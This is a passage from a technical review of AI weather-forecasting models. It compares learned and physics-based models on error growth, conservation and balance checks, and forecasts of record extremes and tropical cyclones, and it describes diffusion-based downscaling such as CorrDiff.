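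Their better argument is that generative models, which do not average, also miss the butterfly effect. GenCast missed it in Selz and Craig's test, as did a diffusion model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on PlaSim. (They also cite FourCastNet as a model with little smoothing, but Selz and Craig found it to be the smoothest of the six.) The PlaSim and Lorenz 96 data involve no observations and hence no analysis error, so coarse data can produce the failure without analysis error.

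The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Coarse data leave out fast processes, so the next state is uncertain. Because of that uncertainty, models trained on squared error produce smooth forecasts, while generative models produce varied, sharp ones. Neither kind of training restores the missing processes that would make tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly.

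### A fault or a source of skill

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the lack of a butterfly effect in learned models helps to explain why their forecasts are so good. A finer grid usually improves a physics-based model, because the model relies less on approximate formulas for storms and clouds, but it also adds fast small-scale motions whose errors quickly spread to the large-scale flow. A learned model can learn the average effect of storms on that flow without simulating them, and so avoids this source of error.

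This would also help to explain why about 40 years of data are enough. An older estimate of about 10³⁰ years assumed that forecasters would search the record for a near-copy of today's weather and read off what happened next. Coarse data make the problem easier because tiny differences matter less. Neural networks also do more than look up similar cases, and they can apply what they learn from one region to another.

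Many physics-based weather models deliberately omit sound waves, which take a lot of computation to simulate and have almost no effect on the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that this is only a partial precedent for training AI models on coarse data, because the small scales missing from that data have a large effect. They regard coarse data as an advantage for predicting large-scale weather days ahead but a defect for representing how the atmosphere works. They expect the defect to matter most in long climate simulations, and they ask whether it contributes to poor forecasts of unprecedented extremes.

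There is little sign that slow error growth makes forecasts overconfident at today's level of starting uncertainty, since growth rates converge after two days and GenCast's ensemble spread is close to its error. That calibration comes from training on past weather, and past forecast errors already include any contribution from the butterfly effect. It might not hold if starting states became much more accurate. If their uncertainty fell to a hundredth of its present size, a model without the butterfly effect would overestimate by several days how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

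To restore the butterfly effect, Selz and Craig suggest training a probabilistic model, with the CRPS, on ensembles from a physics-based model whose members start almost identical. They expect such a model to work only for perturbations of the size it was trained on, which would make it of little use in forecasting. It would also imitate the physics-based model rather than the atmosphere. The hybrid approach has not worked so far, because NeuralGCM's small-scale physics still comes from a network trained on ERA5.

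### Mass, energy and balance

Kasteleyn and colleagues checked daily forecasts for 2020 against simpler rules. The table gives their results for ten-day forecasts. Drifts in water and energy are measured relative to ERA5's trend, and the last two rows show how much more or less unbalanced a forecast is than ERA5. Zero is the ideal value in every row.

| Ten-day forecasts | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM |
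|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in dry air (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 |
| Drift in water (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Drift in total energy (% per day) | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Excess wind imbalance (m/s) | +0.17 | +1.76 | +2.08 | −0.50 |
| Excess vertical imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.67 | −12.26 | −19.45 | −11.92 |

The amount of dry air in the atmosphere is constant over ten days, but GraphCast lost about 0.03% of it, which would lower the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hPa. The amount of water drifted more, rising nearly 2% in GraphCast and falling nearly 3% in Pangu-Weather.

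HRES, a physics-based model, lost about 1% of its water, and its energy drifted more than that of GraphCast, a learned model, so these checks do not separate physics-based models from learned ones. NeuralGCM appears to perform best overall, but Kasteleyn and colleagues had to use ERA5's surface pressure to calculate its mass. Its near-perfect score for dry air is therefore weak evidence that the model conserves dry air.

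The wind test uses geostrophic balance. Away from the equator, the force from pressure differences nearly cancels the deflecting effect of the Earth's rotation, so the slope of a pressure surface implies a wind. Its eastward part is

$$u_g = -\frac{1}{f R}\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \phi}$$

where $\Phi$ is the geopotential, $\phi$ the latitude, $R$ the Earth's radius and $f$ the strength of the rotation effect at that latitude. Real winds depart from this value, especially in storms. A good forecast should depart from it as much as ERA5 does, and a perfectly balanced one would be wrong.

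Kasteleyn and colleagues judge that HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather follow ERA5 in how they link pressure and wind. After ten days, though, the two learned models had about 2 m/s of extra imbalance, while HRES had almost none. FuXi's extra imbalance reached 29 m/s, which they interpret as a breakdown in the link. Much of the imbalance could come from noise at single grid points, which they suspect in FuXi's spectra. Small bumps in a pressure field have steep slopes, and the formula turns steep slopes into strong implied winds. This effect is about four times stronger at 10° latitude, the edge of the test area, than at 45°, because $f$ is smaller there.

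The vertical test checks hydrostatic balance, which ties the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature, since warm air takes up more space. All the learned models became more balanced than ERA5 as lead time increased. For GraphCast, the difference corresponds to about 0.13 K in the temperature of a layer about 4 km thick. Kasteleyn and colleagues see the excess balance as a loss of natural variability, but they also attribute most of ERA5's imbalance to interpolation between heights and to data assimilation, and losing those artefacts would not harm a forecast. A forecast can therefore score better on a balance test simply because it is smoother.

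Kasteleyn and colleagues have not yet extended the checks to generative models, and they did not have data on evaporation or vertical winds for all the models. The tests therefore cover the large-scale balances that learned models handle best, and leave out the storms where the butterfly effect begins.

### Whether learned models have physics of their own

A learned model that fails a test based on a physics-based simulation might still follow laws of some other kind. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, propose that it does. Inside a network such as GraphCast, every mesh point has a long list of numbers that describes the atmosphere there. Each layer of the network adds a small change to the list:

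$$X_{i+1} = X_i + v_i(X_i)$$

With many thin layers, this becomes a differential equation, like those of physics, in which depth in the network plays the role of time. Craig and colleagues treat each mesh point as a particle that moves through the space of possible lists and is influenced by other particles at a distance. They suggest that the particles move toward the minimum of a quantity resembling the free energy of thermodynamics:

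$$F = \iint W(X,X')\,d\alpha\,d\alpha' + \int V(X)\,d\alpha + \int \log\alpha\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the distribution of the particles, $W$ describes how pairs of them interact, $V$ depends on each particle's own position, and the last term favours spreading them out. Training would determine $W$ and $V$.

The evidence so far is indirect. The five-day forecast errors of learned models resemble one another more than they resemble those of physics-based models. Craig and colleagues also compared the internal representations of GraphCast and Aurora by testing whether the same pairs of weather situations have similar representations in both networks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored about 0.8 in the tropics and 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes. Comparisons of language models with image models typically give 0.06 to 0.22.

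The proposal also predicts that a network should make its largest changes first, and that these should be at the largest scales. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, tested this by reading out unfinished forecasts after each of the 16 processing blocks in GraphCast, the 48 in Aurora and the 32 in ArchesWeather. Each network's decoder, the part that turns its internal numbers into a weather map, expects the numbers from the last block. The researchers therefore trained a simple conversion for each earlier block:

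$$\tilde{X}_F = W_i\,\tilde{X}_i + b_i$$

where $\tilde{X}_i$ is the internal state after block $i$, $\tilde{X}_F$ is its estimate of the final state, and the matrix $W_i$ and the offset $b_i$ are the same everywhere on the globe.

In all three models, the early blocks mainly adjusted large scales and the later blocks smaller ones. Winds and pressure were in geostrophic balance at large scales from the beginning, but reached balance at the mesoscale only in later blocks. Small scales in the atmosphere also adjust to a balanced large-scale flow, so the networks are doing more than blending past maps. But the conversions were themselves trained to match the final state, so they could have produced part of this order.

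Simpler causes could explain much of this evidence. GraphCast and Aurora both learned from ECMWF data, which may be enough to explain their similar internal descriptions and similar errors. Squared and absolute error give the most weight to large scales, which would also favour correcting those first. Craig and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and do not yet know what the coordinates of the particles mean physically. Until someone works out $W$ and $V$ for a trained model, no one can use the theory to predict how that model will respond to a new situation.

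If the proposal is right, a missing butterfly effect might be a property of a different but valid description of large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues similarly warn that disagreement with a numerical simulation does not by itself make a learned model wrong. Neither argument can justify error growth that disappears when the model runs on another processor, because the atmosphere's behaviour does not depend on computer hardware.

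## Extreme events in tests and in operational use

The processes missing from learned models may matter most when the weather goes beyond anything in the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of these models. Other researchers reply that the apparent failures come largely from comparing a smooth best guess with a single physical simulation. They add that generative models beat physics-based ensembles even on record-breaking heat.

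### Records in heat, cold and wind

The main evidence of failure comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind near the ground in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for values beyond these limits in 2018 and 2020. In 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heat wave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

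Across all land forecasts for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES at most lead times for temperature, as did GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather for wind. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, and they forecast too few records overall.

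Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Physics-based models have no such cap, because their equations apply equally to weather that has not happened before. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic AI models to share the problem, because they learn from the same data.

They also tried to rule out simple explanations. In one test, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down:

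$$\text{scaled forecast} = \text{forecast} + \text{gain} \times \text{forecast standard deviation}$$

Raising the gain catches more heat records but also produces more false alarms. HRES still had the better trade-off between detected records and false alarms for all three kinds of record, so the learned models' problem is not only that they underpredict extremes. HRES also had smaller errors than the operational version of GraphCast on the events that both forecast as records.

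### What grading on records does to a score

Choosing events by their outcome leads to what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma: someone who predicts a record every day will score very well if only record days are counted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and also report other measures. Selecting events this way also produces the growing error that they interpret as a cap.

To see why, scale the temperature $Y$ to mean 0 and variance 1, as in the earlier example, and let $M$ be the ideal conditional mean, with correlation $\rho$ with the truth. If both follow bell curves, the average forecast for days that turn out to have temperature $y$ is

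$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid Y=y] = \rho^2 y$$

With a correlation of 0.98, days 10 degrees above normal get an average forecast of 9.6 degrees above normal, and days 20 degrees above normal get 19.2. The shortfall doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 degrees even though the calculation does not cap the forecasts. A larger error for larger records is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model cannot extrapolate, as *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also points out.

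But this does not explain why HRES did better. A perfect single simulation is a random draw $X$ from the possible outcomes, and its unpredictable part has no connection with what actually happened. On record days it therefore falls short by the same average amount as the conditional mean, and its own scatter adds to the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-Y)^2 \mid \text{record}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(M-Y)^2 \mid \text{record}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(X-M)^2 \mid \text{record}\right]$$

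An ideal conditional mean should beat an ideal single run even when both are graded on observed records. Wessel and colleagues argue that such grading favours HRES because a single run does not shrink towards the mean. That is wrong for ideal forecasts, so HRES must owe its lead to something else.

One possible explanation is the reference data. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the learned models against ERA5, and HRES against its own starting analyses, as is common practice, but they took the historical limits for both from ERA5. In 2020, HRES's analyses exceeded the ERA5 wind limits 338,235 times, more than six times as often as ERA5 did. Many of these cases probably reflect lasting differences between the two datasets, because HRES's finer grid has windier ridges and coasts. HRES forecasts would reproduce such "records" easily, since the analyses come from the same model.

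Wessel and colleagues found a sign of this in heat records from 2022. HRES was higher than the ENS mean in more than 80% of them, whereas a random draw from the same distribution would be higher about half the time. At the time, ENS ran on a coarser grid than HRES, so the local climate of HRES was closer to that of the analyses used as the truth.

The choice of reference data does not fully explain HRES's advantage. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison using HRES's analyses as the truth for all models, with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and HRES still performed better. This is striking for GraphCast, because its developers had fine-tuned that version on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

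Van Velthoven and colleagues then changed the reference while keeping the forecasts and events fixed. They used a coarser 1.5° grid, forecasts for 2020 and records since 1979. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three learned models had lower errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors when measured against its own analyses. The same reversal appeared in errors over all days, so it has little to do with extremes.

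For wind, HRES had a smaller error than the learned models on observed records, with every combination of references and at every lead time tested. The learned models' deficit looks real, and averaging wind components probably contributes to it. This averaging makes their wind speeds lower than even an ideal conditional mean of speed would be, so the argument for using the conditional mean on records does not apply.

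### Information in a muted forecast

A forecast can underestimate extremes and still be informative. Suppose a smooth model never forecasts more than 36 °C for some city, but whenever it forecasts 35 °C or more, the temperature reaches 38 to 40 °C. Anyone who knows the model's history can use its forecasts to issue good heat warnings.

*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a score. The method uses all of a model's forecasts at one place and lead time, with the observed outcomes, to fit a probability distribution to each forecast value. The fit minimizes the CRPS under the constraint that a higher forecast never implies a lower distribution of outcomes. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so halving every departure from normal would leave the score unchanged. The method therefore removes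 the penalty for smoothing. It also removes any bias in HRES, whose raw output weather services normally correct before publishing.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, extended the method to extremes with the threshold-weighted CRPS:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_r(F,y) = \int_r^\infty \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

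Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be $z$ or less, the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ was $z$ or less and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is the record. The score equals the ordinary CRPS calculated after raising every forecast and observed value below the record to the record. It avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it also counts days without a record, when a forecast that put probability above the record is penalized for the false alarm.

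Biegert and colleagues applied the score to 702 forecasts from 2020 at each point of a 1.5° grid. GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records at every lead time and for every variable they considered, including temperature, wind, pressure and rain. Across all variables and lead times, FuXi was the best model for the top 1% of values at 28% of grid points, GraphCast at 26% and HRES at 19%.

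These scores measure potential performance, which no forecaster could have achieved in advance, because the researchers fitted the distributions to the same year that they scored. A forecaster who fitted them to past data would give every new record a probability of zero, because the distributions contain only values that have already occurred. When the researchers fitted the method to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly held for the top and bottom 1% of values, but the loss of accuracy generally grew for more extreme thresholds.

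A second experiment by the same group gave a less favourable result. They started Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora from the same analyses as HRES and checked all the forecasts of 2022 records against those analyses. HRES had the best potential score at short lead times, and no model led consistently at longer ones. The learned models erred mostly by missing records, and HRES by raising false alarms. Most of the difference between the models came from calibration, and little from their ability to tell record days from ordinary ones.

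The shift test of Zhang and colleagues should have agreed with this result, since adding the same amount to every forecast in a cell and month also leaves their order unchanged. Instead, HRES clearly won, possibly because the test used one gain for the whole globe, while Biegert and colleagues fitted each grid point separately. A model that underestimates extremes by different amounts in different places would do much better under local correction. Different reference data could also explain some of the disagreement.

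### Ensembles and record heat

Wessel and colleagues avoid the question of what a single forecast represents by comparing ensembles. They used forecasts from 2022 up to five days ahead, on a 0.25° grid over land, from ENS, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast. Each system started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and they treated HRES's analyses as the truth. They again took the historical limits from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, but separately for each hour of the day, so that an unusually hot night could also count as a record.

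They added a fourth contestant, because weather services rarely publish raw ensemble output. It is a standard statistical correction of ENS, which replaces the members with a bell curve whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ depend on the mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ of the ensemble:

$$\mu = a + b\,m + \text{seasonal terms}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \gamma + \delta s^2$$

The researchers estimated the coefficients for each grid cell and lead time from forecasts for 2018 and 2019. The table compares the four systems. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if not.

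| | ENS | ENS, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble members | 50 | 51 | 56 | 64 |
| Improvement in CRPS over ENS, all days, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score over ENS, heat records, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed per record forecast, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

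The learned ensembles predicted far more of the records and forecast them about as often as they occurred. They also still outperformed ENS on records, where a soft cap should have hurt them most. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' expectation that probabilistic models would fail in the same way as deterministic ones. Their advantage over ENS shrank from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

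London broke its 1979–2017 temperature record on 19 July 2022, during a European heat wave. The ensembles gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead, but at both 36 and 12 hours ahead every ENS member was cooler than the observed temperature. GenCast in particular still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

Even a perfectly calibrated 50-member ensemble would have outcomes above all its members about 2% of the time, and more often among records, because selecting records also selects outcomes that were hard to forecast. Larger ensembles miss slightly fewer simply because they have more members. More importantly, a simple correction cut ENS's misses to the level of the learned models (third column). Most of those misses therefore came from local errors and too little spread near the ground, and the large-scale forecast already contained the warning.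 The corrected ensemble overshot, forecasting about 40% more records than occurred, which is one reason the learned models still beat it on the Brier score.

Scores for record-breaking events also depend on the reference. HRES's analyses contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the two learned ensembles lost most of their lead, and ENS had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC, which is night over most of the land. A learned ensemble learns the local climate of its training data, so a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did very well on 2020 records when scored against ERA5, but worse than any other system when scored against HRES's analyses.

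Weather stations offer a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of ENS three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days, when it is daytime over most of the land. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. All the systems missed many more records than on the grid. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, and 62 to 63% were hotter than every member of ENS. No model that forecasts for 28 km squares can represent every valley and city.

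The evidence of Wessel and colleagues covers one year and one variable. Temperature near the ground varies smoothly, so it gives large samples and its extremes are among the easier ones for a learned model to predict. ECMWF has also moved ENS to a finer grid since 2022.

### Wind, cold and larger margins

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the ensemble test to cold and wind. For 2022, they compared ENS with WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast on a 1° grid. They also raised the bar beyond the record in steps:

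$$u(k) = r + k\,s$$

where $r$ is the old record, $s$ is the standard deviation of that month's highest values from year to year, and $k$ sets how far the threshold lies beyond the record. For cold, the step goes downwards.

When verified against ERA5, all four learned ensembles beat ENS on heat and cold records from two to ten days ahead. At two days, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34% better for heat and 34 to 41% better for cold. By ten days, the gains for heat fell to between 2 and 10%. For wind records at two days, three of the four were 16 to 19% better than ENS, and GenCast-mini was 29% worse.

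The gains for heat grew with the margin, reaching 55 to 62% two days ahead at $k=2$. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 28 cases in the year, counting each grid cell and time separately, exceeded the old heat record by that much. ENS forecast such events about eight times as often as they occurred, so most of the learned models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, the ordinary CRPS of WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than that of ENS. Selecting cases by outcome favours ENS here, but 28 events are too few to show that any system forecasts extreme records well. The cold result is more convincing, because all four learned ensembles also had smaller tail errors than ENS on the 203 events that exceeded the old cold record by the same margin.

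At the same margin, ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast extreme winds over land more than five times as often as they occurred, and it scored worse than ENS. A generative model avoids the systematic weakening that averaging causes in deterministic models, but its probabilities for rare winds can still be too high.

Some of the heat advantage may also be an artefact of taking the record limits from ERA5, because models trained on ERA5 share its climate and ENS does not. When forecasts were judged against HRES's analyses, the three systems trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than ENS at the old heat record and better only at larger margins above it.

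### Events unlike any in the training data

A value that breaks a local record may still fall within the range of a global model's training data. Data that include the Sahara contain temperatures far above London's record, though not over London. Forecasting a local record is therefore only a weak test of extrapolation, and the better test is to remove a kind of event from the training data altogether.

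In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, another left out tropical cyclones of Category 3 or stronger (sustained winds of about 50 m/s or more), and others left out the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin. They tested the models on a set of Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

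All versions of FourCastNet had similar scores for global weather. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms properly, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. The versions trained without strong storms from a single basin kept some skill there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. This is direct evidence of the weakness that Zhang and colleagues suspected, because only the training data changed. However, FourCastNet is deterministic and produces very smooth forecasts, and the experiment does not show how well a generative model would perform.

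The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought about twice as much rain as any event in that region in the training data. GraphCast still forecast it accurately eight days ahead, and FuXi forecast it but with too little rain. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) attribute GraphCast's success to similar or stronger storms from other regions in its training data. They call this transfer between regions translocation, and they found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker storms. Zhang and colleagues interpret the case in the same way.

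This helps explain why the results differ. Record heat in one city usually resembles heat that has occurred somewhere else, and learned ensembles forecast it well. A storm stronger than any in the global record has no such precedent. One event is not enough to establish how often models can apply what they learned from extremes in one region to another. A warming climate will also keep producing unprecedented heat in the hottest places.

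### Storm strength

In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which killed 16 people in northern Europe in November 2023. The forecasts came from four deterministic models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two versions of FourCastNet. All four captured the storm's large-scale shape and its position relative to the jet stream, which governed how fast it deepened. All four also underestimated the strongest winds, so a forecaster relying on them would have expected a severe storm without knowing how severe. None reproduced the sharp temperature contrast along the front that wrapped round the storm's centre, and only some had the pocket of warm air at its core.

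In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested generative models on a larger sample, 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. They compared GenCast and FourCastNet 3 with ENS on storms from 2021 to 2023, and compared FGN (the method behind WeatherNext 2) and an operational GenCast with ENS on storms from 2025.

Earlier evaluations had usually measured the distance from the observed storm to the average of the ensemble members' tracks, which may match none of the likely paths. The team instead turned the members' positions into a probability map and scored the probability at the storm's true position. In 2025, FGN scored better than ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and GenCast did for 78%. In 2021–2023, the version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ENS for 68% of storms. FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures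 within the storms more accurately.

FGN and GenCast both forecast cyclone peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times, while the ENS average stayed within 10% of the reference. The two models' winds and pressures resembled ERA5's, even though their developers had fine-tuned them on ECMWF's sharper analyses. FourCastNet 3 had a smaller wind bias than GenCast for about the first six days but worse scores overall near the cyclones, so a good CRPS does not guarantee an accurate peak wind forecast.

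Both models reproduce the link between wind and pressure, so a failure there does not explain their weak winds. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the peak winds and the lowest pressures separately for each model, which removes any overall bias, and correlated the ranks. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for the ECMWF analyses. Deeper storms have stronger winds in both models, but the storms are generally too shallow and too weak. Since neither model averages over outcomes as a deterministic one does, the training data are a likelier cause. ERA5 itself makes tropical cyclones too weak, and fine-tuning on a few years of data may not be enough to undo the effect of pretraining on decades of data.

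The team chose the storms after the fact and scored positions only for members that had a matching storm. The test therefore does not count false alarms, so a model that often forecast cyclones that did not occur would not score worse.

### Weather services and hurricane seasons

ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day as a test from October 2023 before it adopted the model, and it still runs the physics-based forecasts alongside. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that replaced the first operational one in August 2025 to correct a fault in its rain forecasts. The new version is 4 to 6% more accurate than the test version, mainly because the developers trained it on more years of data. A new final layer stops the network from producing negative rain, which improved rain scores by up to 12%, mostly for light rain. The developers still trained it on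 squared error and accept that such models smooth their forecasts at longer lead times. They value it partly because it takes less computing to train than an ensemble model, so they can test new features on it.

AIFS Single can make storms too weak, as it did with Storm Amy. But ECMWF's forecasters can compare its forecasts with those from AIFS ENS and the physics-based ensemble, both of which produce sharp members.

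Hurricane forecasting is the most demanding operational test, because forecasters must commit to a forecast before the outcome is known. The US National Hurricane Center has used learned models since June 2025. It ranks Google DeepMind's cyclone model among its best tools, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026). The same article reports that the model, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

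The results for track and strength again differ, though less than in the retrospective tests. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. Its track forecasts were up to 30% better five days ahead. Its strength forecasts only matched the official ones, but that is still a marked improvement on FGN and GenCast, whose winds were too weak.

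The training data probably explain part of the improvement. *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes training the model on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as on reanalysis, so the model learned from measured storm strength and not only from ERA5's weakened storms. If this is the reason, better training targets can correct forecasts that make cyclones too weak.

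Lowry's figures cover only the first part of one season, and a few storms can dominate such averages. The official forecast is also not independent of the model, because the center's forecasters see the model's output before they issue their own forecast. They can correct the model's errors, but they can also be too cautious about following it when it is right.

### Reading a single smooth forecast

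Researchers give users different advice depending on which evidence they trust. Sebastian Engelke, who worked on the record study with Zhang, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". The study recommends running both kinds of model in parallel. Wessel and colleagues advise judging and using forecasts of extremes as ensembles, where learned and physics-based systems provide the same kind of forecast.

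Many users still see only one map from a deterministic model. Wessel and colleagues explain that this map estimates an average, so users should not treat it as a physically consistent picture of what the atmosphere might do. A shallow low on a five-day map can mean that a shallow low is likely, or that a deep one is likely but its position is uncertain, and users cannot tell which from the map alone.

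Biegert and colleagues describe how a forecaster can still use such a map. If the forecast temperature is just below the threshold for a heat warning, the forecast taken literally means no warning is needed. But a forecaster who knows that extreme heat has often followed similar forecasts will see a real chance of crossing the threshold. That knowledge depends on an archive of the same model's past forecasts for the same place. Retraining the model, as ECMWF did about six months after adopting AIFS Single, can make the archive out of date.

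## Generated detail in downscaling and short-range rain forecasts

Even a sharp global forecast gives one value for each square about 28 km wide, while a flood warning may concern a single valley. Downscaling turns the coarse map into a finer one. Traditionally, a regional physics-based model simulates the area on a fine grid and takes the weather at its edges from the global forecast. This needs so much computing that weather services can run only a few ensemble members. Learned downscaling instead trains a network on pairs of coarse and fine maps, and the trained network runs in seconds or minutes.

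Many fine-scale rain maps can fit the same coarse map. For example, a coarse map might give an average of 2 mm of rain for a square 25 km wide, which contains about 156 cells on a 2 km grid. That average could come from drizzle of 2 mm in every cell, or from a thunderstorm that drops 52 mm on six cells anywhere in the square and leaves the rest dry. A network trained on squared error returns the average of these possibilities, which looks like drizzle.

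The coarse map constrains small-scale detail more in some places than in others. Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models*, contrast the Amazon, where it constrains the small-scale winds only weakly, with the Himalayas, where the terrain and the large-scale flow determine most of them. They state, without showing the comparison, that deterministic and generative downscaling differ little over the Himalayas.

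### A regression plus a generated remainder

The common design comes from CorrDiff, a model from Nvidia and Taiwan's weather agency. In *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling*, Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues (2023) trained it on three years of hourly data to turn 25 km ERA5 maps of the Taiwan area into 2 km maps. The 2 km training maps came from a regional physics-based model that takes in radar measurements. CorrDiff produces temperature, wind and radar echo strength, which stands in for rain and is not among the model's inputs.

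A diffusion model trained to do the whole job at once learned slowly and produced incoherent maps, so the team split the task. They interpolate the coarse maps onto the fine grid and train a network on squared error, which estimates the average of the possible fine maps. They then subtract this estimate from the true fine maps and train a diffusion model on the remainders. To downscale a new map, they run the regression once, let the diffusion model turn random noise into a remainder in about a dozen refinements, and add the two:

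$$\hat{y} = f(x) + g(x, f(x), \epsilon)$$

Here $x$ is the interpolated coarse input, $f$ the regression, $g$ the diffusion model and $\epsilon$ the noise. The notation is from *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025), which applies the design to China. The remainder is easier to learn than the full map because it varies less. ArchesWeatherGen uses the same split for forecasting.

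The generated remainder is one plausible draw that fits the coarse map. It does not recover what the weather was doing inside the square. Where the coarse map and the training data leave a storm's position open, the random noise decides it, and the noise has no connection with that day's weather. CorrDiff's scores against the fine simulation in 2021 fit this description:

| Variable | Regression alone, absolute error | Average of 32 CorrDiff samples, absolute error | CorrDiff ensemble, CRPS |
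|---|---|---|---|
| Radar echo (dBZ) | 2.51 | 2.54 | 1.90 |
| Temperature (K) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Eastward wind (m/s) | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

CorrDiff's CRPS is 14 to 24% better than the regression's, which equals the regression's absolute error. The average of CorrDiff's samples is no better than the regression as a best guess, so the gain comes from describing the uncertainty. That description is imperfect, because the ensemble had too little spread for most variables.

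The diffusion step restored variability that the regression had lost, at wavelengths of 10 to 200 km for wind and at all scales for the radar echo. The echo still had too little variance at wavelengths above 100 km and too much between 10 and 50 km. Temperature needed little added variability, since the network can learn the effect of hills directly.

Typhoon Haikui, in September 2023, was a harder test. Typhoons were very rare in the training data. The strongest winds, averaged around the storm's centre, were 22 m/s in ERA5, 33 m/s in CorrDiff and 45 m/s in the regional simulation. The ring of strongest winds had a radius of 75 km in ERA5, 50 km in CorrDiff and 25 km in the simulation. CorrDiff made the ring too large for Haikui, but tended to make it too small across a larger set of typhoon cases from 1980 to 2020. It also generates each hour separately, so a rain band can change shape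 from one hour to the next for no physical reason.

### ECMWF's version

Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues train a diffusion model to turn 100 km ensemble forecasts into 30 km ones. They add the residual it generates to a plain interpolation of the coarse forecast, rather than to a regression model's prediction, to avoid the kind of overfitting that ArchesWeatherGen's developers had to counter.

Each training pair consists of a coarse and a fine ECMWF physics-based forecast from the same starting state. The two forecasts drift apart with lead time, so the team used only the first 72 hours. Otherwise, the network would learn to correct large-scale differences instead of adding detail.

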